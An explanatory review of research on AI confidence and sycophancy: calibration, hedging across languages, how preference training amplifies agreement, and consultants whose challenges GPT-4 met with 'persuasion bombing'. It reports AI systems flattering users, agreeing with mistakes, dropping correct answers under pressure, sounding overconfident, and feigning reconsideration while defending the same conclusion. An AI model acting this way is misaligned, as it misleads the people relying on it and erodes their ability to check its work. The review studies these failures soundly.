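An assistant can have a low calibration error and still not help users choose which answers to check. If the assistant in the example, which got 72 answers right, had stated 72% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped the user find the 28 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings score 0.5 on average, and ratings that are always higher for right answers than for wrong ones score 1.

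*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) used both measures to compare users' confidence with the models' own. The study took a model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. Participants read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. The table shows discrimination when participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

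| Model | The model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of that information reached the people reading the explanations. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, users' calibration error was about 0.29, and people who claimed to know the subject did no better than those who didn't. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. On an ordinary mix of easier questions, the same users' estimates would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

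On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The participants were members of the public without specialist knowledge, so following the model was mostly reasonable. Specialists might have spotted more of the model's mistakes, but this experiment can't show that.

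### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

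The extra words did not help them judge. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the sure and unsure wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue, as two-route theories of persuasion would predict for readers who lack the knowledge to test an argument. Short answers aren't necessarily safer, because an expert may need the long explanation to find the faulty step.

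### What a hedge changes

Users do respond to hedges. In the same experiments, they had less confidence in answers that began "I am somewhat sure" than in those that began "I am sure", and even less in those that began "I am not sure", regardless of which model wrote them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured the effect of particular phrases in a simulated trivia task.

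| Opening phrase | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All these figures are multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably received only about 25 judgments, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The difference between 4% and 92% is far too large to be chance. But participants in this kind of task had little information besides the phrase, so its effect looks stronger than it would be alongside a full answer.

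People can come to rely on an assistant in this way even if it doesn't claim to be certain. In related experiments, people relied more on plain statements such as "The answer is…" than on emphatic ones. Models rarely say how certain they are unless asked. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies, and it never declined to answer. Even if every hedged reply had been wrong, nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers would have had no hedge.

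Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, tested whether hedges help people make better decisions. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, and some of them saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with the system less often, felt less confident in it and answered more questions correctly. The gain seems to have come from participants accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

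Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the trials where the two agreed. In those trials, users' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but users' own answers were no more accurate. Users could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they couldn't improve on it because they didn't know the subject and had no source to consult. A hedge is more useful to a lawyer who can check the answer in a case database.

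### The same certainty in other languages

How certain a model sounds also depends on the language it writes in. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to say how sure they were. GPT-4o used strongly confident wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones, although it was about five points less accurate in Mandarin. Most of its Japanese answers included a hedge. These differences follow the habits of each language's speakers, so readers can infer little from them about how much the model knows.

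The English results also show that a sure tone is better evidence of accuracy from some models than from others. GPT-4o got about 81% of the questions right overall and 89% of those it answered in strongly confident terms, so its tone would have helped a reader judge whether an answer was right. The larger of the two Llama models, an openly available family from Meta, got about 67% right overall and 64% when it sounded certain. Its certainty was no guide to accuracy, as in the example of the assistant that always sounds sure.

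Rathi and colleagues then asked bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese to answer hard geography questions in both languages. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI system's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. At every level of confidence, including hedges, they relied on Japanese openings more than on the English equivalents. Readers who expect hedges out of politeness discount them, so the extra hedging in Japanese protected people less than it seemed to.

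To estimate the harm, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate of reliance on confident wording by the rate at which confident answers were wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and about 12% in Japanese. These are projections, since the two rates come from different questions and nobody observed participants accepting those wrong answers. The data also don't fully support the word "overrely" in the title, because someone who relies on 66% of answers that are right 89% of the time may be relying too little, depending on how long it takes to look things up. The Japanese results are a better reason for concern, because they show that hedges tested in one language may not have the same effect in another.

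### Stated confidence in 2026

Newer measurements are mixed and depend heavily on the model and the difficulty of the questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two recent models to give a numerical confidence for each of their answers to 99 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 5 got 92% right with a calibration error of 0.048, and DeepSeek Flash got 91% right with an error of 0.029. Both reported clearly lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, with discrimination of 0.94 and 0.96.

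These are good results on easy questions, but the two models made only 17 mistakes between them, far too few to establish how well their confidence indicates errors. Confidence also moved by 4 to 8 points on average when the researchers asked about the same fixed answers in equivalent words, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold that a firm might use to decide what to check. Asking the question again did not reliably expose errors either. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so with two of its eight.

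*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports far larger gaps, but in small models of the kind that can run on a single device. Its main results come from five models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the values set during training. On a hard test with ten options per question, these models got between 16% and 29% right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher. The least accurate model was right about one time in six, while its stated confidence averaged about 94%. On easier tests, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

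Those figures don't describe the large assistants most professionals use. But neither study tested a large current model on questions it often gets wrong, which is where users most need a warning. Both studies also had the models give their confidence as a number. A model may accurately report 60% confidence when asked, yet write the same answer in fluent, unhedged prose when nobody asks.

The role a model is given can also affect how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration errors reached 44 points and varied widely with the role. If current assistants behave similarly, an instruction to act as a senior partner advising a client could change how sure the reply sounds without changing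 the model's knowledge.

### What a confident mistake costs

The confidence heuristic has a limit, because people can lose trust in an adviser who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave people testimony from two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. At first people found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had made the same error about something else they had done that day, though only the confident one had claimed to be sure of it. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded from a follow-up that people presume confidence signals accuracy until they learn how well the two match in a given person.

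AI systems can lose trust in the same way. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that as few as five confident errors noticeably reduced users' trust, and that the loss persisted over later interactions. This loss of trust also made people and the system less effective together, presumably because users rejected good advice as well as bad. When the errors were all on one type of question, however, trust dropped for that type. Learning this way would help the accountant, whose assistant errs only on recent changes.

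Some evidence suggests that certain people discount extreme confidence even before an adviser makes an error. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was quite certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who got more enjoyment from thinking tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thinking and being reflective are different traits, but together the two results give little reason to assume that thoughtful professionals are immune to confident advice.

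### When nobody finds out

Sah and colleagues show how much people's correction for misplaced confidence depends on learning who was right. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and guessed again, with prizes for accuracy. The researchers varied whether the advisers were right and whether they were about 95% or about 30% confident. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible, at 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for unconfident advisers who were just as wrong. The advisers' accuracy determined how far participants moved towards the advice, and their confidence had no measurable effect.

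In a second study, with 377 participants, some got the feedback for free, some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, and the rest got none. Without feedback, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.93 when the adviser was confident and 0.60 when the adviser was unconfident. Whether the advice was right made no difference (0.77 and 0.79). Participants without feedback rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible than did participants who could see that the advice was right, but they followed their advice just as closely.

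The condition in which participants had to pay for feedback is closest to professional work, where people can usually check advice but have to spend time doing so. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever paid to find out whether the advice was right, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Participants again gave more weight on average to advice from confident advisers, at 0.77 against 0.54. Among those who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence no longer made a difference, though people who chose to check may already have been less easily swayed.

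A confident tone makes wrong advice persuasive. It also leads users to think the assistant makes fewer mistakes, which discourages the check that would reveal the error.

Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, many professionals never find out. A flawed contract clause may never reach a court, and a patient who got the wrong advice may go to another doctor. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes most of the feedback people get in life as "spotty, delayed, and biased". It gives the example of police officers, who grow more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience.

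Even regular checking may take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose an assistant always sounds sure and is wrong 5% of the time, and a user thoroughly checks one answer in ten, chosen at random. The user finds about one confident error in every 200 answers, and needs about 1,000 answers to find the five that were enough to damage trust in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study. At 20 questions a day, that takes 50 working days, and the user will have accepted about 45 other wrong answers in that time.

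## How agreement and warmth win trust

People can also come to trust a computer because it is pleasant to them, and they did so long before computers could hold a conversation. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the generic feedback group did, and they responded much like the group that got sincere praise.

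The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference between flattery and sincere praise. It also measured only feelings and opinions, so it doesn't show whether people would have taken the computer's advice. That question matters more with today's assistants, which can agree with a user's mistake and supply reasons for it.

### Warmth, agreement and giving way

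Researchers use the word sycophancy for agreeing with, flattering or affirming a user more than the facts warrant. It covers several behaviours that need not go together. Suppose an accountant wrongly tells an assistant that a client can deduct a certain expense. The assistant might thank the accountant for raising such a careful point, which is only a warm tone. It might confirm that the client can deduct the expense, which is agreement with a mistaken view. Or it might correct the accountant and then drop the correction when the accountant insists, which is giving way under pressure. An assistant can confirm a mistake or drop a correction without being warm.

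Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much these behaviours differ. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only for a good reason. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm the user before raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even when the user was wrong. The baseline persona had no extra instructions.

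| Persona | Replies that validated the user | Took both sides of the same quarrel | Correct with no pressure | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 19% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78% | 25% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 41% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 63% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different tests, so only comparisons between personas within each column are meaningful. All four personas did about equally well on a hard knowledge test with no user opinion in the question. Their scores differed widely on the other test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The hard-sycophantic persona gave up nearly all its correct answers on that test, despite matching the others on knowledge.

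The soft and hard personas validated users equally often, but after repeated pressure the soft one was still correct about five times as often. So a user can't tell from an assistant's warmth whether it will stick to a correct answer. The kind of pressure also matters. When a user merely questioned an answer, even the hard-sycophantic persona switched to a wrong one only 15.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the objective persona.

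The instructions told that persona to back down, so the 8.7% is not an estimate of how commercial assistants behave. The baseline's 59.6% is closer to what an ordinary user of this model would get. Models can also make the opposite mistake and defend wrong answers.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The largest experiments on how agreement affects people concern their private lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people did.

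The overall 49% figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because it is close to the average of three results. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, they affirmed the act 47% of the time. If the 48% is in percentage points, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the advice questions. If it is a relative increase, they affirmed about 58%. Either way, they affirmed users much more often than people did.

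Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a quarrel that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat.

People who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The effects were smallest in the live chats, where people knew the whole story and had presumably already made up their minds. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with the sycophantic model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The sycophantic replies also raised trust in the model by 6% to 9% in two of the experiments,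 and people said they were more likely to use the model again.

One experiment tested warmth separately from agreement by writing each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that asking an assistant to drop the compliments would do little to protect a user's judgement if the assistant kept agreeing with them.

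Another experiment told some people that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a human. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the adviser less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often used words like "objective" and "fair" to describe a model that had only repeated their own view.

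These experiments studied personal quarrels, not professional work. People in a quarrel have a reputation and a self-image to defend and usually can't look up who was right, whereas an accountant asking about a deduction has less at stake personally and can consult the rule. The results could apply when professionals ask about their own drafts or decisions, but the experiments didn't test that.

Cheng and colleagues compared replies that supported participants with replies that disapproved of them, so their experiments can't show how much of the difference came from support making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. They say they had no neutral condition, and that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet support.

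Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, did compare an agreeing AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). In an additional study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blame and perspective-taking differ from feeling in the right, but it suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving replies.

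### What people prefer and what serves them

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled AIs (one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging) and choose one to continue with. All three AIs had the same instructions about tone. The agreeing AI was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

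In another of their experiments, 391 people rated either the agreeing or the neutral AI on the support it had given them. The agreeing AI scored higher on emotional support and on making people feel certain about what to do next, but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives. People seem to know that the agreeing AI isn't giving them better information, but they like the conversation more anyway.

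Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 3.66 for respect, while the hard-sycophantic one scored 4.47. The objective persona also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The sycophantic personas did not score measurably higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal.

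Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different settings, though they describe the result as a gap between the two. The objective persona kept its correct answers in an automated test. Its low ratings came from conversations about matters of opinion, where participants never saw it defend a fact. So the ratings don't show that people would rate an assistant lower for being right about a tax rule.

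The personas also differed in more than agreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone separately. They instructed the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies short and admit uncertainty, and the soft-sycophantic one to sound confident and avoid expressing doubt. People tend to prefer advisers who sound sure, so the objective persona may have lost some trust by hedging. It may also have lost some by keeping its replies short. A version that disagreed kindly and at greater length might have been trusted more.

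In a second experiment, 198 people each drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from their persona. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.30 points on average, and the final quality did not differ measurably between personas. But the comparisons were too uncertain to rule out differences of up to about 0.2 points, two thirds of the average gain. An assistant that goes along with the writer's ideas also does little harm in this task, because someone complaining about the wrong headphones is unlikely to hold a mistaken belief that ruins the email.

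### When the user starts from a mistake

Agreement does more harm in work where the user's first idea may be wrong, because it makes the assistant less useful as a second opinion. Suppose an accountant is right on 80 of 100 questions and asks a colleague about each. The colleague agrees with 72 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. When the colleague agrees, the accountant is right 72 times out of 76, or 95%. Now suppose an assistant agrees with 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. When the assistant agrees, the accountant is right 76 times out of 92, or 83%, which is hardly better than the 80% the accountant gets right alone.

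Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, observed this kind of harm in a technical task. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted faults, in 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student used a different chatbot for each program. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood. One had instructions to support the student's beliefs whether or not they were correct. The other had none and usually corrected the student's mistakes.

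Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% was not measurably better than leaving the program alone. Students in both conditions asked about mistaken ideas equally often and relied on the chatbot to a similar extent, but those with the sycophantic chatbot spent much more of their time acting on advice that could not help. One student got code for an irrelevant fix, took this as a sign that the approach was right, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run.

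Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Afterwards, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. Some had noticed that one session went worse but blamed their own questions. Although they didn't recognise the cause, they did say that the sycophantic chatbot had offered fewer alternative ideas and that their program had improved less.

The size of the effect is probably specific to this setup. The notes on the students' misunderstandings came from another model that had seen the solutions, so the correcting chatbot was better informed than an ordinary assistant. The students were beginners, there were few of them, and their results varied widely. An expert would probably have rejected some of the advice.

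In the pilot sessions, students who only asked what was wrong with the code revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots behaved much alike. Bo and colleagues therefore had the students write down their own ideas before starting. Much of the harm apparently depended on students revealing which answer they expected, as someone does by opening with "I think the problem is…"

This probably explains why the writing experiment found no difference and the debugging experiment found a large one. A program with a planted fault doesn't improve until somebody finds the fault, and a student looking in the wrong place needs to be told.

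### When flattery backfires

People sometimes notice that an assistant is simply agreeing with them, and then they trust it less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use their assistant on the first question and could choose whether to use it on the other two. Of those given standard ChatGPT, 94% used and followed it throughout, compared with 58% of those given the agreeing version.

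Carro concludes that people distrust the agreeing behaviour itself, even if they never learn that it misled them. The trust questionnaires only partly support this. Trust fell measurably among people who saw the correct answers but not among those who didn't. Of the 16 people in the second group who used the agreeing version and followed it to the end, 15 said its answers were not reliable or accurate. They may have followed it anyway because the rules barred them from looking anything up.

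It is also unclear what put people off. Carro says the agreement was highly exaggerated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fawning tone from that of the wrong answers. An assistant that only repeats the user's guess is useless for a quiz, so it made sense to stop using it whether or not the user felt flattered.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied tone and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with an AI that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either changed its position to match the user's or kept presenting both sides. The table shows participants' ratings of the AI's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

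| Tone | Came round to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise and agreement together made the AI seem the least genuine. One participant compared it to a "yes man". When the tone was neutral, agreement made the AI seem more genuine, and some participants took it as proof that they had argued well. Sun and Wang warn that agreement in a neutral tone may lead people to trust an AI too much.

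The evidence for this is weak. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, neither gap between the two columns would be convincing on its own, and the overall pattern only just reached statistical significance. People also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary AI 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. The effect on trust is an estimate based on how trust varied with authenticity.

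In their experiment on style, Cheng and colleagues found that taking a person's side raised moral trust (belief in the model's integrity) less when the model's manner was warm. Warmth did not reduce the effect of taking their side on how right people felt. People may therefore become suspicious of an overly warm assistant and still leave the conversation surer of themselves.

### Why assistants acquire this manner

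Developers train a language model on text and then adjust it using people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that raters choose reply A over reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

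If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one 50% of the time. Suppose a user misstates a tax rule, and reply A agrees while reply B corrects the mistake. If 60% of raters choose A, the formula fits when A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4.

The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply has one score and every correcting reply another, the result is

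new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(training strength × score gap)

Suppose the original model agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time. Training raises that to 39% at a strength of 1, 59% at 3, and 76% at 5, even though the raters preferred agreement only by 60 to 40. If 60% of them had preferred the correction, training at a strength of 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

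In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with false views when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. The effect nearly disappears when the original model already gives the same answer whatever the user believes, because there is then little variation for training to amplify. In their computer experiments, scores that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour shifted in every setup they tried. They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the score, so that training can't make the model more sycophantic than it was.

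Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that raters prefer agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described the replies in a preference data set by 23 features and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. A simple model based on these features predicted the choice correctly 71% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness when other things were equal.

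*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding by reexamining similar data from three collections and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies that raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters are right to prefer a reply that agrees with a correct user. Problems arise when raters prefer agreement with a mistaken user, and when a reward model learns to favor agreement without learning when the user is right.

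The same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters like, including a confident tone. If 60% of raters choose the reply without a hedge, training will make hedges rarer, whether or not the assistant has good reason to be confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined preference data and found that raters were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Preference training can therefore push an assistant towards both agreement and overconfidence. However, Shapira and colleagues analyse only agreement, so the extension to confidence is an inference from the formula and the raters' bias.

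Users' own ratings can have the same effect as those of paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Bo and colleagues quote the company's explanation that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". This is a developer's account of its own mistake, and no published experiment isolates the cause, but it is what the theory would predict.

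A later OpenAI model still showed this tendency. Naveed and Fain used it as their baseline, with no added instructions, and its answers matched the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. They did not test GPT-4o the same way, so it is unclear from their figures whether OpenAI's models have become less agreeable since 2025.

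## What happens when a professional challenges the assistant

When consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the model apologised, praised their objections and supplied more data, but kept its recommendation. Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing" in their working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. A professional who objects to an answer might expect the assistant to back down, because training on people's preferences tends to make an assistant agree with its user.

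### The consultants and their task

The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an account from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that the researchers followed 72 BCG employees and logged 4,339 prompts (messages to the model). They then sorted GPT-4's replies by persuasive tactic.

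The task closely matches one from a larger experiment at BCG in May and June 2023. Consultants in that experiment had up to an hour to write a company's chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words on which of its three brands (for men, women and children) to invest in to increase revenue. They worked from a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The researchers chose the task because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly, so the consultants had good reason to check its answers.

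The professionals checked GPT-4's answers by asking it to verify a fact, pointing out an inconsistency or telling it that they disagreed. Randazzo and colleagues grouped GPT-4's replies under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies contained |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologies that treated errors as minor, visible calculations, and suggestions that the user had caused the problem |
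| Logic | Comparisons, precise-looking figures, and new framings of the analysis that supported the same conclusion |
| Emotion | The consultant's own wording, praise for their points, talk of what "we" should do, and confidence about the outcome |

According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants kept challenging it. It first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of these appeals.

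### One exchange, step by step

In an invented example, womenswear sales rise from €50 million to €55 million and menswear sales from €30 million to €39 million. GPT-4 recommends investing in womenswear because it has "the strongest growth", but menswear grew by 30% and womenswear by only 10%.

The consultant asks GPT-4 to confirm the growth figures. GPT-4 repeats the recommendation and adds a table of each brand's revenue, margins and market size. The table may be accurate, but it mostly shows how large the brands are, which the consultant did not ask about.

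The consultant works out the two growth rates and sends them to GPT-4. It apologises for the confusion and writes "You are correct in your assessment", a phrase from the real transcripts. It corrects the figures, then recommends womenswear again because the brand has more customers.

When the consultant asks why the recommendation hasn't changed, GPT-4 responds with line-by-line calculations, a quote from an interview about loyal customers and an assurance that "we" can be confident in womenswear. The consultant now has more reasons to choose womenswear than at the start, although the original reason turned out to be false.

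Some of the new reasons may be good. A large customer base could be worth more than a high growth rate, so womenswear could still be the right choice even though the first argument for it failed. But the consultant needs to check the new reasons against the spreadsheet and ask whether they would have justified womenswear from the beginning. The apology and corrected figures make it look as though GPT-4 has reconsidered, when it may only have replaced one argument with another.

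### Why some accounts say 244 consultants

Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72 in the *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the task and 72 of them challenged it.

A companion paper by some of the same researchers supports this. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, they studied 244 BCG staff who used GPT-4 to choose between three brands of a fictional company. The 2023 experiment gave its version of the task to 373 consultants, who had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and some training. If the three groups were equal in size, about 249 people had GPT-4, which is close to 244. Walsh also describes the 72 as consultants "who attempted to validate GPT-4 outputs".

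The prompt count also fits the larger group better. The 4,339 prompts average about 18 per person across 244 people, which is plausible for an hour's work, but 60 per person, or one a minute, across 72 people. In Fortune (2026), the researchers report a similar total of nearly 5,000 interactions for the 244 consultants in the companion study.

If this is right, most of the 4,339 prompts were not challenges, and about 170 of the 244 consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way the researchers counted. Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, puts the number of challenges at 132, or fewer than two per challenger. The claim about how GPT-4 responds to objections would then be based on 132 exchanges about a single business case.

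### What the study measured

The study measured what GPT-4 wrote rather than what the consultants decided. Neither Walsh nor MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, reports how many consultants gave up a correct recommendation because of a reply. That summary says only that the extra data "could overwhelm" users and lead them to override their own judgement. Randazzo goes further, telling Walsh that the human ends up persuaded, "or just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. That may well happen, but showing it would require recording each consultant's view before and after the reply.

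In the 2023 experiment, consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand less often than those without it. But some of those with GPT-4 copied its first answer without objecting, so we can't tell from this result how its replies to objections affected consultants' choices.

The companion paper sorts the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60% were "cyborgs", who worked through the whole task in conversation with GPT-4, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. Another 14% were "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for narrow questions. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked for a growth-rate formula and then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining 27% handed nearly all the work to GPT-4.

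The centaurs were the most accurate, as we would expect if arguing with GPT-4 is a poor way to check its answers. But only about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%) were centaurs, and the consultants chose how they worked, so those who did their own calculations may have been better analysts to begin with.

### Does a challenge cause the persuasion?

Randazzo and colleagues argue that checking GPT-4's answer triggers the persuasive reply. Their study of 72 consultants could not test this because it had no comparison group. To test it, researchers could give two groups of consultants the same GPT-4 answer, then have one group challenge it and the other ask an ordinary follow-up question.

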